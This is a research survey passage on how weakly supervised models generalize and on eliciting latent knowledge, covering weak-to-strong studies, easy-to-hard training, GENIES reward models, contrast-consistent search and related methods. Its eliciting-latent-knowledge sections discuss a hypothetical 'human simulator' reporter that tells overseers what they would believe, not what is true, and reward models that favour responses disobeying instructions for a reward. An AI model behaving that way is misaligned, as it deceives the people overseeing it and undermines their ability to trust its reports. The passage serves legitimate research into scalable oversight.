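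EleutherAI then tried to use what is salient in the student's activations more directly, by training simple probes on Llama's frozen middle layer with the weak labels. They used the probes to classify new inputs, to remove suspicious training labels, or to replace those labels. All three methods did poorly compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training. EleutherAI suggest that ordinary fine-tuning may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks. A handful of failed methods at one model size is limited evidence for this, since the confidence term had its large effect only in much larger students.

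Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) varied how much pretraining the student had, which neither study above did. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they trained students from 154 saved stages of Pythia's pretraining and 317 of OLMo's. The students had about 7 billion parameters and their supervisors about 1 billion. The tasks were to predict which replies people would judge more helpful or more harmless. Students from the earliest stages, including the first 15 of Pythia's, failed to beat their supervisors. Students from later stages improved, overtook their supervisors and then levelled off.

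This supports the claim that pretraining creates what the weak labels draw out. A linear probe's accuracy at each stage also predicted the student's success better than pretraining loss did. For Pythia on harmlessness, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in the student's success. But each student was also a linear classifier on a frozen model, so the probe measured nearly the same thing as the result it predicted.

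### Proofs that weak labels can activate a pretrained feature

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) also try to show mathematically how weak labels could draw out a feature. They study networks with one hidden layer that learn to predict a reward. The reward is a sum of contributions from several tasks, each depending only on how far the input extends in one hidden direction. Pretraining has not taught the student the direction for the target task, but it has narrowed the search from all *d* dimensions of the input to a subspace of *s* dimensions. The student generates inputs that lie mostly in this subspace, the weak supervisor scores them, and the student trains on a transformed version of the scores.

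Awano and Suzuki prove that the student then finds the direction after a number of examples that grows roughly as *s*^1.5, almost regardless of *d*. Their simulation used *d* = 1,024 and *s* = 128, which makes *s*^1.5 about 1,450. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels, with inputs spread over all the dimensions, would need about *d*² × *s*, or 134 million. These figures leave out constant factors, but the simulation showed a gap of the same kind. Within 10,000 steps of weak supervision, the suitable neurons had an alignment of about 0.95 with the target direction, where 1 is perfect. Ordinary fine-tuning had not reached that alignment after 20 million steps. It had also turned neurons for a related task towards the target, so the network was losing a feature it already had.

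The student under weak supervision also had better-chosen inputs and a helpful transformation of the labels, so the comparison doesn't show that weak labels are better than correct ones. Burns and colleagues' students trained on fixed datasets. The theorem guarantees only that the student's error falls to a level that depends partly on the supervisor's error, so it doesn't prove that the student becomes better than its supervisor at the target task. Awano and Suzuki count the student as ahead because it learns the target direction and keeps its knowledge of other tasks, which the specialised supervisor never had. Their result covers only the direction the hidden-layer neurons learn, not the accuracy of the network's predictions.

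Yao and colleagues offer a different account of why students improve and then stall. In their model, two effects act during fine-tuning on a student that pretraining has brought close enough to the intended rule. One moves the student towards the intended rule and weakens as it gets closer. The other comes from the supervisor's bias, and the limit on its size doesn't shrink. The student therefore improves until the two effects are about equal. The proof shows that the student beats a supervisor whose own rule lies outside the region where this analysis holds. If the supervisor is inside the region, the bound on the student's final error is looser than the bound on the supervisor's, so the proof doesn't establish which is better.

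Other theories explain the student's advantage differently. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024), the strong model's features emphasize the true direction more than the weak model's do. With enough weak labels, the student can learn the task even when those labels are barely better than guesses and it fits all of them. *A transfer learning framework for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues, 2025) proves that weak supervision can draw out latent knowledge, but that plain fine-tuning on weak labels has fundamental limits, which a method based on refining the labels can overcome. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves weak-to-strong generalization for a student that starts from random weights and has no pretrained features. The student's advantage there comes from its nonlinear architecture, so a student that beats its supervisor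 is not by itself evidence that the task was already salient.

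## Training on easy inputs and testing on hard ones

GPT-4 usually outperformed the GPT-2-level supervisor whose labels it learned from, but that supervisor had labelled examples of every difficulty. The supervisor here has labels for 100 easier answers but none for the 1,000 harder ones. Her model has to generalize from the easier answers to the harder ones, and the result depends on which answers it treats as similar.

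### Labels that spread between neighbours

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) illustrates this with a very crude supervisor for film reviews. It labels a review positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves other reviews unlabeled. A student that only counts words can fit these labels perfectly by putting all its weight on the two words, but it can then only guess on the other reviews. A linear probe on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents sentences with similar meanings in similar ways, does much better on them.

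To make this precise, the researchers define the neighbourhood *N*(*x*) of an input *x* as the set of inputs similar to it, such as its paraphrases or the inputs with nearby activations. Suppose *A* and *B* are two groups of inputs. *B* expands to *A*, with constants *c* and *q*, if every subset *U* that makes up more than a share *q* of *B* satisfies

P(*N*(*U*) | *A*) > *c* × P(*U* | *B*)

The left side is the share of *A* that has a neighbour in *U*, and P(*U* | *B*) is the share of *B* that lies in *U*. With *c* = 0.8, for example, the neighbours of any tenth of *B* must make up more than 8% of *A*.

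Now take all the inputs of one true class, such as positive reviews. Let *A* be the ones the supervisor labelled and *B* the rest. A share α of the labels in *A* are wrong, the student disagrees with a share *e* of those labels, and it misclassifies an unknown share *u* of *B*. Suppose the student always gives neighbours the same answer, and *B* expands to both the correctly and the wrongly labelled parts of *A*. The student's mistakes in *B* then carry over to at least a share *cu* of the correctly labelled inputs, where they contradict the labels. Its right answers in *B* carry over to at least *c*(1 − *u*) of the wrongly labelled inputs, where they contradict the labels too. So

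*e* ≥ (1 − α)*cu* + α*c*(1 − *u*)

which rearranges to

*u* ≤ (*e* − *c*α) / (*c*(1 − 2α))

The full theorem adds a term for inputs whose neighbours get different answers, and its main term never falls below *q*. The table gives the bound when 10% of the labels are wrong and the student disagrees with 12% of all labels.

| Expansion *c* | Largest possible error on unlabelled inputs |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.5% |
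| 0.8 | 6.3% |
| 0.5 | 17.5% |
| 0.2 | 62.5% |

A student that fits the labels well can make few mistakes on unlabelled inputs if those inputs have enough neighbours among the labelled inputs of the same class. If they are poorly connected to the labelled inputs, the guaranteed accuracy is lower than guessing would give.

Lang and colleagues checked the condition on reviews from the film site IMDb, using a paraphrasing model to produce neighbours. The SentenceBERT student saw labels only for reviews with one of the two words. On reviews with neither word, it misclassified at most 16% of the negative ones and 29% of the positive ones in five training runs, below the bounds of 37% and 33%. The test covered only one dataset and one rule. The true bounds may also be looser, because the researchers could only approximate the worst-case expansion.

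Suppose the supervisor with 100 answers has a model that represents answers mainly by their tone. The neighbours of a hesitant correct answer are then other hesitant answers, and all the hesitant answers she labelled were wrong, so the model would reject it. The theorem's condition fails because the hesitant correct answers have no neighbours among the labelled correct ones. She could instead define neighbours as rewordings with the same content, including those that change the tone. The condition might then hold, but a model that judges by tone would treat neighbours differently, so the guarantee would not cover it. She can test for this without knowing which answers are correct, by rewording them and checking whether the model's verdict changes, but such a test only detects shortcuts that someone has thought of.

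### Inputs with both easy and hard features

Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, ask which training inputs could help a model generalize from easy cases to hard ones. In their setup, the supervisor can use only easy features, while the student can also use hard ones. Some inputs have only easy features, some have only hard features, and some have both. The supervisor can reliably label inputs with both by using their easy features, so the student can learn from these inputs which hard features go with which label. It can then use the hard features to label inputs that have no easy ones.

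Suppose 1,000 inputs consist of 500 easy ones, 100 with both kinds of feature and 400 hard ones. The supervisor is right on 95% of the first two groups and 50% of the third. The table compares her with two students who match her on the first two groups.

| Inputs | Number | Supervisor right | Student that learns the hard feature at 90% | Student that learns a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy feature only | 500 | 475 | 475 | 475 |
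| Both features | 100 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Hard feature only | 400 | 200 | 360 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 770 (77%) | 930 (93%) | 770 (77%) |

The shortcut here is a feature, such as a confident tone, that matches the labels on the first two groups but is unrelated to the right answer on the third.

Only the labels on the 100 overlapping inputs give evidence for the hard feature. If the feature is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the supervisor's, it matches her labels on 86 of them (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05). On the 400 hard inputs her labels are no better than coin flips, so it matches about 200. The total is 286 matches out of 500, compared with 250 expected by chance and a standard deviation of about 11. With only 10 overlapping inputs, it would match about 209 of 410, compared with 205 by chance, which is far too small a difference to notice. Dropping the 400 unreliable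 labels would help a great deal, because 86 matches out of 100 is much stronger evidence than 286 out of 500.

Overlap doesn't determine which feature the student learns. If a confident tone also matches about 86 of the 100 labels, the data support it just as well as the hard feature. The student might also learn the easy feature, which matches 95 of those labels. Shah and colleagues' networks ignored complex features in a similar situation. The mechanism therefore works best for students that rely on several features at once, or for which pretraining has made the hard feature easy to use.

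Shin and colleagues tested linear students. In a simulation with logistic regression, the student improved on its supervisor mainly on inputs with only hard features. They also used EleutherAI's pair of language models on 19 of its datasets, with linear probes on the larger model as the students. Real inputs don't come sorted, so they estimated which group each one belonged to. If the supervisor had low confidence on an input, they assumed it had only hard features. Among the rest, they looked for inputs whose activations were most like those of the hard-only inputs.

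Students generally improved as the share of overlapping inputs in the training data rose. With few overlapping inputs, students could do worse than their supervisor, and with many they could approach the accuracy of training on correct labels. This fits the theory, but raising the share also removes hard inputs with unreliable labels, so part of the improvement may come from cleaner data. The researchers note that a high share sometimes meant a small training set, because the dataset contained few overlapping inputs.

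### Correct labels on easy questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, gave models correct labels for easy questions only and tested them on hard ones. They used four datasets: school science questions, high-school and college questions in science and mathematics, general-knowledge questions that require combining facts, and school mathematics problems. They used six measures of how hard a question is for people, such as its school grade or the number of reasoning steps. The main model, Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, learned from eight or ten examples in a prompt, from fine-tuning, or through a linear probe.

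Their score resembles the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong experiments, but its lower reference point is the model with no training examples:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

The measure compares accuracy on hard questions after training on easy questions, on hard questions and on none. If these accuracies are 58%, 60% and 50%, training on easy questions recovers 8 of the 10 points gained by training on hard ones, or 80%.

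With prompting, the model recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap on every measure of difficulty. The result was similar for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When hard questions cost twice as much to label, a linear probe more often did better with the larger set of easy questions that the same budget could buy. On the high-school and college questions, it also did better with easy data when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

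Hase and colleagues suggest that a few easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, regardless of difficulty. To test whether the examples only show the model the answer format, they tried trivially simple questions in the same format. Accuracy still varied with how hard the example questions were. Examples helped less when they were much easier than the test questions. On college questions, the model recovered 74% of the gap after examples from eighth-grade science and 57% after examples from third grade.

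The researchers couldn't rule out that the models had seen the test questions in pretraining. They also needed correct answers to score the models, so they used only hard questions that people can answer. And shortcuts may rarely have conflicted with the labels, since nobody chose the hard questions to make an attractive wrong rule fail.

### Training a judge instead of a problem solver

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, fine-tuned Llemma, a language model for mathematics, on solutions to competition problems with five levels of difficulty. They trained it on either levels 1 to 3, which they treated as easy, or all five levels. In the comparison with the largest gap, the 34-billion-parameter version solved 32.2% of the test problems after training on the easy levels and 35.4% after training on all five. The test included every level, and levels 4 and 5 make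 up about 55% of the dataset. If the whole 3.2-point gap came from those two levels, the gap on them would be nearly 6 points.

Their larger gains came from training a reward model to score solutions to easy problems, then using it to score attempts at hard ones. Reinforcement learning with these scores brought the 7-billion-parameter Llemma to 34.0% accuracy. Ordinary fine-tuning on all five levels had given it at most 31.4% when it answered each problem once. Taking the most common answer from 256 attempts raised that to 41.6%. The 34-billion-parameter version reached 52.5% when the reward model ranked 1,024 candidate solutions to each problem. Sun and colleagues argue that judging a solution is easier than producing one, so the ability to judge extends further from easy problems to hard ones. Mathematics is a favourable case for this, since a solution to a hard problem consists of steps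 that someone can check one by one.

Good labels on easy problems aren't always better than bad ones on hard problems. He, Yin and Peng (2024), in *Guiding Through Complexity*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on worked solutions, either to hard mathematics problems or to the easier subproblems within them. Training on hard solutions whose final answers were wrong 90% of the time beat training on subproblem solutions that were wrong 10% of the time, by about 11 points on one benchmark. A solution with a wrong final answer can contain many valid steps, while a wrong multiple-choice label contains nothing useful. This may explain why the result differs from the finding that noisier labels can make hard data the worse choice. Among teachers with a similar rate of wrong answers, He and colleagues found that those with more faulty steps produced worse students, by 12 points in one pair.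 The result is therefore weak evidence that noisy supervision on hard problems would work for a supervisor who can only accept or reject answers.

### When the gap in difficulty is large

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* compared broad groups of easy and hard questions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, divided each of six benchmarks into ten equal groups, and ranked questions by how hard they are for models. Their rankings came from the published results of more than 4,000 language models per benchmark, through a formula from educational testing:

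P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is a model's ability and β is a question's difficulty. A model has a 73% chance of answering correctly if its ability is one unit above the question's difficulty, and a 27% chance if it is one unit below. Fitting the formula to all the results estimates θ and β together.

They then fine-tuned seven Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time. Gains were largest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and sometimes a model did worse than before training. On a hard general-knowledge benchmark, a model trained on the easiest tenth of the questions did well on nearby groups but quickly lost its advantage from the middle of the difficulty range upwards. Training on hard questions didn't reliably help with easy ones either. On the school science benchmark that Hase and colleagues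 had used, training on any group gave almost no gain on the others.

Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overestimated how well training on easy inputs carries over to hard ones, partly because human ratings don't isolate what is hard for a model. Most human measures of difficulty had little or no correlation with their own measure. The strongest correlation was for answer length on one mathematics benchmark (0.56), but on another benchmark the correlation for length was −0.28. Their models, unlike the earlier ones, had already been trained to answer questions. This could also matter, because a few hundred more examples had less to add and could easily do harm.

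A supervisor lacks labels where questions are hard for people, so the human difficulty scale describes her situation better than the one based on model errors. If those questions are no harder than usual for the model, training on her easy labels may generalize well to them. If most models also get them wrong, the ten-group results suggest that easy labels alone will help much less. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (2024) similarly hypothesizes that ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo generalizes less well as problems get harder. Training on a mixture of difficulties may be safer. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, where a teacher model gives feedback on text the student model has written, and reports that students generally did worse after training on very easy or very hard problems than on a varied mixture.

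Difficulty may also matter less than the form of the problem. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on easier instances improved results on harder ones for every method tested except plain fine-tuning. When the same procedure appeared in a different representation, the improvement was almost zero or negative. So a change of representation that seems small to a person can make inputs less alike for a model than several extra steps of reasoning do. This is consistent with the idea that a model extends labels to inputs it treats as similar.

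### Reward models that favour likely text

Most of these tests raise the difficulty without making another feature conflict with the intended one. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested both changes. They trained reward models to choose which of two responses better follows an instruction, then tested them on another kind of instruction. Their 69 pairs of training and test sets are either "extreme" or "probing". In extreme pairs, the two sets differ greatly, for example in subject, language or difficulty. Probing pairs test whether the model learned a particular wrong rule. In one, the instruction says not to answer in capital letters but mentions a $100 reward for doing so.

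Fine-tuned LLaMA-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model from Meta, did well on many extreme pairs. After training on Python programming, it chose the better answer to 84% of US history questions. But it often failed on the probing pairs, where it tended to prefer responses that disobeyed the instruction for a reward or repeated human misconceptions. It also preferred accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones. A model that had learned to judge whether responses follow instructions would not make these errors.

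Clymer and colleagues compared the trained models with a simple rule, which is to choose the response to which the pretrained model assigns the higher probability after the instruction. They call this preferring low perplexity, where perplexity measures how improbable the model rates a text. On average, the trained LLaMA-30B agreed with this rule on 70% of test examples and with the correct answers on 66%. Where the rule did badly, the trained model tended to do badly too (correlation 0.7). The four-point difference is small, but the shared failures are harder to dismiss, because the model reached close to 100% accuracy on most of the test tasks when trained on them directly, so it could usually learn the right distinction from labels.

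The more probable response was also the better one in 78% of the training examples for extreme pairs and 67% for probing pairs, so the models might have learned to use probability as a shortcut. If so, they should rely on probability more when it fits the training labels better, but the correlation was weak (0.2). The researchers suggest instead that features common in pretraining text, such as a helpful or agreeable persona, are more salient, and that these features tend to make a response more probable. They call their evidence for this weak. It's hard to separate the two explanations by looking at probability alone, since both predict a preference for text that resembles the internet.

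Among LLaMA models of up to 30 billion parameters, larger ones were more accurate on extreme pairs but, on average, no more accurate on probing pairs. The larger models also shared more of their mistakes with the probability rule.

### Comparing ways to train a reward model

The team collected 15 difficult pairs into a benchmark, GENIES, and compared several training methods on it. Their score measures the improvement over the probability rule:

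gain = (accuracy after training on the first set − accuracy of the probability rule) / accuracy after training on the test task

If the three accuracies are 60%, 50% and 90%, the gain is (60 − 50) / 90, or 11%. A method that matched the accuracy of direct training on every pair would gain about 48% on average. The table's last column gives accuracy after training directly on the benchmark's test tasks.

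| Method | Gain on GENIES | Gain on extreme pairs | Gain on probing pairs | Accuracy with direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass Mean Shift | 12% | 7% | 14% | 86% |
| Linear Artificial Tomography, better version | 9% | 1% | 13% | 84% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 4% | 7% | 9% | 94% |
| Examples in the prompt | 1% | 2% | 0% | 61% |
| Prompt tuning | −1% | −6% | 9% | 84% |

LoRA, the standard method, fine-tunes a small set of added parameters. Prompt tuning trains only a short list of numbers placed before the input text. The top two methods find a direction in the model's activations. Mass Mean Shift uses the difference between the average activations for better and worse responses. Linear Artificial Tomography first prompts the model to consider a concept, such as how well a response follows the instruction.

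LoRA learned its training task best but generalized less well, which suggests that accuracy on familiar examples is a poor basis for choosing a method. But the comparison disadvantages LoRA, because the team picked the 15 pairs partly for being hard for standard fine-tuning. Across all the extreme pairs, LoRA tied with Mass Mean Shift. Mass Mean Shift also scored near or below chance on 6 of the 15 pairs, so reading a direction from the activations doesn't guarantee finding the one for following instructions.

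These models date from 2023, and their particular failures may well have disappeared in current ones. The finding most relevant to newer systems may be that smaller models' accuracy predicted that of larger ones. Across the 69 pairs, LLaMA-30B's accuracy after LoRA fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.90 with the 7-billion-parameter version's and 0.95 with the 13-billion one's. Similarly, the best of Hunter and colleagues' 2026 forecasts of side effects came from running the same fine-tuning on other models. A developer could therefore look for wrong rules in small models before training a large one, though Clymer and colleagues caution that their models were all within a factor of ten in size. They also note that a model could do all their tasks by imitating human judgement, so a method that works on them might fail where a model knows more than people do. They propose testing on tasks where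 models already outperform people, such as predicting the next word of a text.

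## Looking for truth when another feature is more salient

Imitating human judgement is enough to do well on GENIES, but *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a case in which such imitation gives the wrong answer to the question that matters most. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the report, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

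### Two reporters that fit the same labels

In an example from Christiano and colleagues, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system, the predictor, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People watch the predicted video and choose plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. Under some plans, a thief could swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. The predictor has to take the tampering into account to get the video right, so it has information that the people watching lack. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge.

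To access it, the developers could train a reporter, an extra part that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply labels only for plans they understand. The table shows two reporters that would fit all of these labels.

| What happens in the vault | Can people tell? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
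| The diamond stays | yes | "still there" | "still there" |
| A thief takes it in full view | yes | "gone" | "gone" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | no | "gone" | "still there" |

The direct translator reports what the predictor represents about the diamond. The human simulator reports what a person who watched the video would believe. Mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator, because it makes the same mistakes. If the labels contain no mistakes, the two reporters have the same training error. Adding cases like the last row wouldn't help, because people would label them wrongly.

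### Why the human simulator might be easier to learn

Christiano and colleagues consider penalising complex reporters to favour the direct translator over the human simulator. This might work because the human simulator has to contain a model of how people think about the world, while the translator only needs to specify how the predictor represents each concept people use. But they describe a case where the penalty backfires. The human simulator's complexity depends only on the human model, whereas the translator's complexity can grow with the predictor's. If a predictor represents a room as a vast number of atoms, a rule for counting the people in it could be very long.

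Suppose, with invented figures, that a model of human thinking takes 1 million bits to describe and covers 10,000 concepts. If the translator needs 50 bits per concept, it takes 500,000 bits and is shorter than the human simulator. For a larger and stranger predictor, the translator might need 200 bits per concept, or 2 million in all, and the human simulator would be shorter. On Marty and colleagues' compression theory, more labels of the same kind would not change which reporter the model learns, since both reporters explain every label.

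Christiano and colleagues have more hope for a penalty on computation, because the translator can reuse what the predictor has worked out, while the human simulator has to infer a person's beliefs from the video. That advantage disappears if the inference is easy in all the training cases. They also consider checking a reporter's answers for consistency across many inputs, but suspect there is always some dishonest way to look consistent.

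These arguments show that training could produce the wrong reporter, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy if they can think of any plausible case in which it fails, and they don't estimate how common such cases are. Language models still give reason to worry, because pretraining may already have made people's judgements easy to predict, as the OpenAI researchers warned in their study of weak supervision. If so, the model may contain most of the human simulator before anyone trains a reporter.

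### If capable learners share concepts

The case for optimism is that large language models might think mostly in the same concepts as people, a possibility Christiano and colleagues allow. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a general reason to expect this, called the natural abstraction hypothesis. It holds that a small amount of information about a part of the world is usually enough to predict its effects on distant things, so a wide range of capable learners will settle on roughly the same summaries. "Tree" and "diamond" would be concepts of this kind. The translator would then need few bits per concept, however large the predictor became.

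"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (Huh et al., 2024) presented evidence of such convergence. It compared neural networks by which inputs each one treats as similar. More capable image models were more alike by this measure, and larger language models were more like image models, even though the language models had learned from text and the image models from pictures. The match was still far from complete. All the networks had also learned from data that people selected, such as photographs and web pages, so some of the convergence may come from that selection rather than from the world itself.

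Shared concepts would help the direct translator, but they might help the human simulator just as much, because what people believe is also useful to represent, at least for a model that predicts human text. If the predictor already has a compact concept of "what a person watching would think", then both reporters are simple, and we can't tell from the natural abstraction hypothesis which one training will find.

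### Searching for truth without labels

If human labels can't tell the two reporters apart, one response is not to use them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, look for truth through its logic: a statement and its negation can't both be true. (Collin Burns, the first author, later led the OpenAI study of weak supervisors.) Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

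1. Turn each yes-no question into two statements, one answered "Yes" and one answered "No".
2. Run both through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference between the two groups would be the last word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns the activations for a statement into a probability that it is true.

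The probe gives the "Yes" statement a probability *p*⁺ and the "No" statement a probability *p*⁻. Training minimises the average over all questions of

loss = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term is small when at least one probability is close to 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
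|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The first two rows show opposite answers to the question with the same loss. A probe that gets every question right therefore has no lower loss than one that gets every question wrong. Burns and colleagues reported results for whichever reading of the probe was more accurate, though they describe a way to choose between the two that in principle needs no labels.

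Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with an adjustment that balanced their answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. A prefix with correct answers had much the same effect on the model, perhaps simply because the prompt was unusual, so this result is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems.

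Burns and colleagues conclude that truth is a salient feature in these models. CCS often needed very few questions, and sometimes did well with only one. The researchers also found a similar direction without the CCS loss, by taking the difference between the two activations for each question and finding the direction in which these differences vary most (the top principal component). Classifying by this direction alone gave 70.1% accuracy.

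### Other features satisfy the same loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that the CCS loss can't single out truth. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe can set *p*⁺ to 1 and *p*⁻ to 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question. A set of 1,000 questions has 2^1000 possible patterns of yes-no answers, and for each pattern there is a probe with zero loss.

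The proof doesn't show that training finds such a probe, or that the probe can be linear. CCS has many possible solutions, and the one it reaches depends on the model, the prompt and the training method. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

In one experiment, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and asked for the sentiment of each review. CCS and two other methods that use no labels had done well on the plain reviews, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. The other two methods now sorted the reviews by the added word, while CCS did so in only some of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting weights. The information about sentiment was still present, since a probe trained with correct labels worked well in all the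 team's experiments.

They then replaced the odd words with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose judgement everyone copies, and included her opinion of the review, randomly chosen as positive or negative. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model showed a similarly clear pattern only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. In a subtler version, the prompt didn't state Alice's opinion, but its examples showed that she always answers wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer she would give, while the other methods mostly gave the right one.

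Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes in the experiment with stated opinions may be detecting matching words rather than acting as small human simulators. The prompt contained "positive" or "negative" twice, once in Alice's opinion and once in the proposed answer. A probe that detects whether the two words match would give the same results without representing anyone's belief. This explanation fits the experiment with companies less easily, since that prompt never gave Alice's view of the final text.

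Prompt changes that weren't intended as distractions also affected the results. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, the methods did better when the prompt told the model to interpret each question literally. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a method that had found the model's knowledge shouldn't depend on such wording, and that there is no principled way to choose the best prompt without labels.

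They expect methods that come after CCS to have the same problem. More tests of logical consistency would rule out features like "Banana", but not the beliefs of a sensible person, which are also consistent. A model that predicts text from the internet has reason to represent the beliefs of many different people and groups. Christiano and colleagues similarly suspect that consistency checks alone can't separate an honest reporter from one that is good at seeming honest.

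### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, the feature competing with truth was something in the prompt. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, by Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), it was the model's own answers. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 12 datasets to give correct answers when the prompt contained the name Alice and systematically wrong ones when it contained Bob. In the addition dataset, for example, they trained the models to accept a sum in Bob's prompts if its first digit was one too high.

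They then trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest ones. As with the vault, a probe could learn either of two features, "what is true" or "what the model is about to output", because they always agree on Alice's questions and differ only on Bob's.

The measure of success resembles the performance gap recovered in weak-to-strong experiments. A probe recovers 0% of the gap if it separates true from false no better than one trained on Bob's answers, and 100% if it does as well on Bob's questions as a fully informed probe does on Alice's. The best method, a supervised probe that saw both statements for each question, scored 0.79 at telling true from false, where 0.5 is chance. The scores corresponding to 0% and 100% were 0.53 and 0.87, so it recovered about 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the test questions weren't harder than the training ones.

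| Probe | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, both statements | 75% | not applicable |
| CCS | 54% | 15% |
| Top principal component | 54% | 36% |

These results are the best evidence in this line of work that a probe can generalize from easy, trusted cases to hard, untrusted ones. Probes on middle layers tended to track the truth, but some on later layers followed what the model was about to output. The models may also have been unusually well suited to probing, because fine-tuning them to answer correctly in half of the cases probably made truth easier to read from their activations.

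The main attraction of methods without labels is that they can train on the hard questions themselves, but the last column shows that doing so made them much worse. Questions in a set that mixes both characters and all levels of difficulty differ in more ways, and one of these differences may have been more prominent than truth. Varied wording had a similar effect in tests on one model, Mistral 7B. CCS trained on the easy questions recovered 67% of the gap with a single prompt template and none of it with a mixture of templates, while the supervised probe fell only from 87% to 83%.

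Mallen and colleagues found that the label-free probes rarely learned to copy the model's output, so a probe that did well on Alice's easy questions usually did well on Bob's hard ones too. The supervised probes were more accurate overall but less predictable.

### Labels that predict each other

CCS reads truth from frozen activations. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, instead have a pretrained model write its own labels for a whole dataset. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for labels that would be easy to guess from one another. It scores a set of labels by

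score = α × Σ log P(label *i* | input *i*, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

where α sets the balance between the two parts. To get each probability, the researchers put the other labelled examples into the prompt. The sum is high if the labels follow a concept that the model can pick up from examples.

Suppose the data are four solutions to two math problems, and the two solutions to each problem give different final answers. If the labels follow correctness, the model might give each label a probability of 0.9 after reading the other three, so the log probabilities sum to 4 × ln 0.9, or −0.42. With random labels and probabilities of 0.5, the sum is −2.77. Labeling all four solutions correct could score higher than either, because a model that has seen three examples with the same label may give the fourth a probability of 0.99, for a sum of −0.04. The second part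 of the score prevents this, because two different answers to one problem can't both be correct.

There are too many possible sets of labels to check them all, so ICM builds one up gradually. It starts from about eight examples with random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model assigns the highest probability, fixes any contradictions and compares the new score with the old. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally keeps one that doesn't, though less often as the search goes on. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

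ICM matched fine-tuning on correct labels for judging mathematical solutions and for questions about common misconceptions. It beat fine-tuning on crowd workers' labels for choosing the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies. On the misconception questions, ICM matched fine-tuning on correct labels in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters but fell moderately short in one with 8 billion.

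Another task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached 80%, the same as with correct labels, while five human annotators averaged about 60%. This is closer to the case that matters, since the people couldn't have supplied good labels. The team also used the method to train a reward model for an assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. Anthropic's reward model for a larger system gave this assistant about the same average score as an assistant trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower ones on mathematics and coding.

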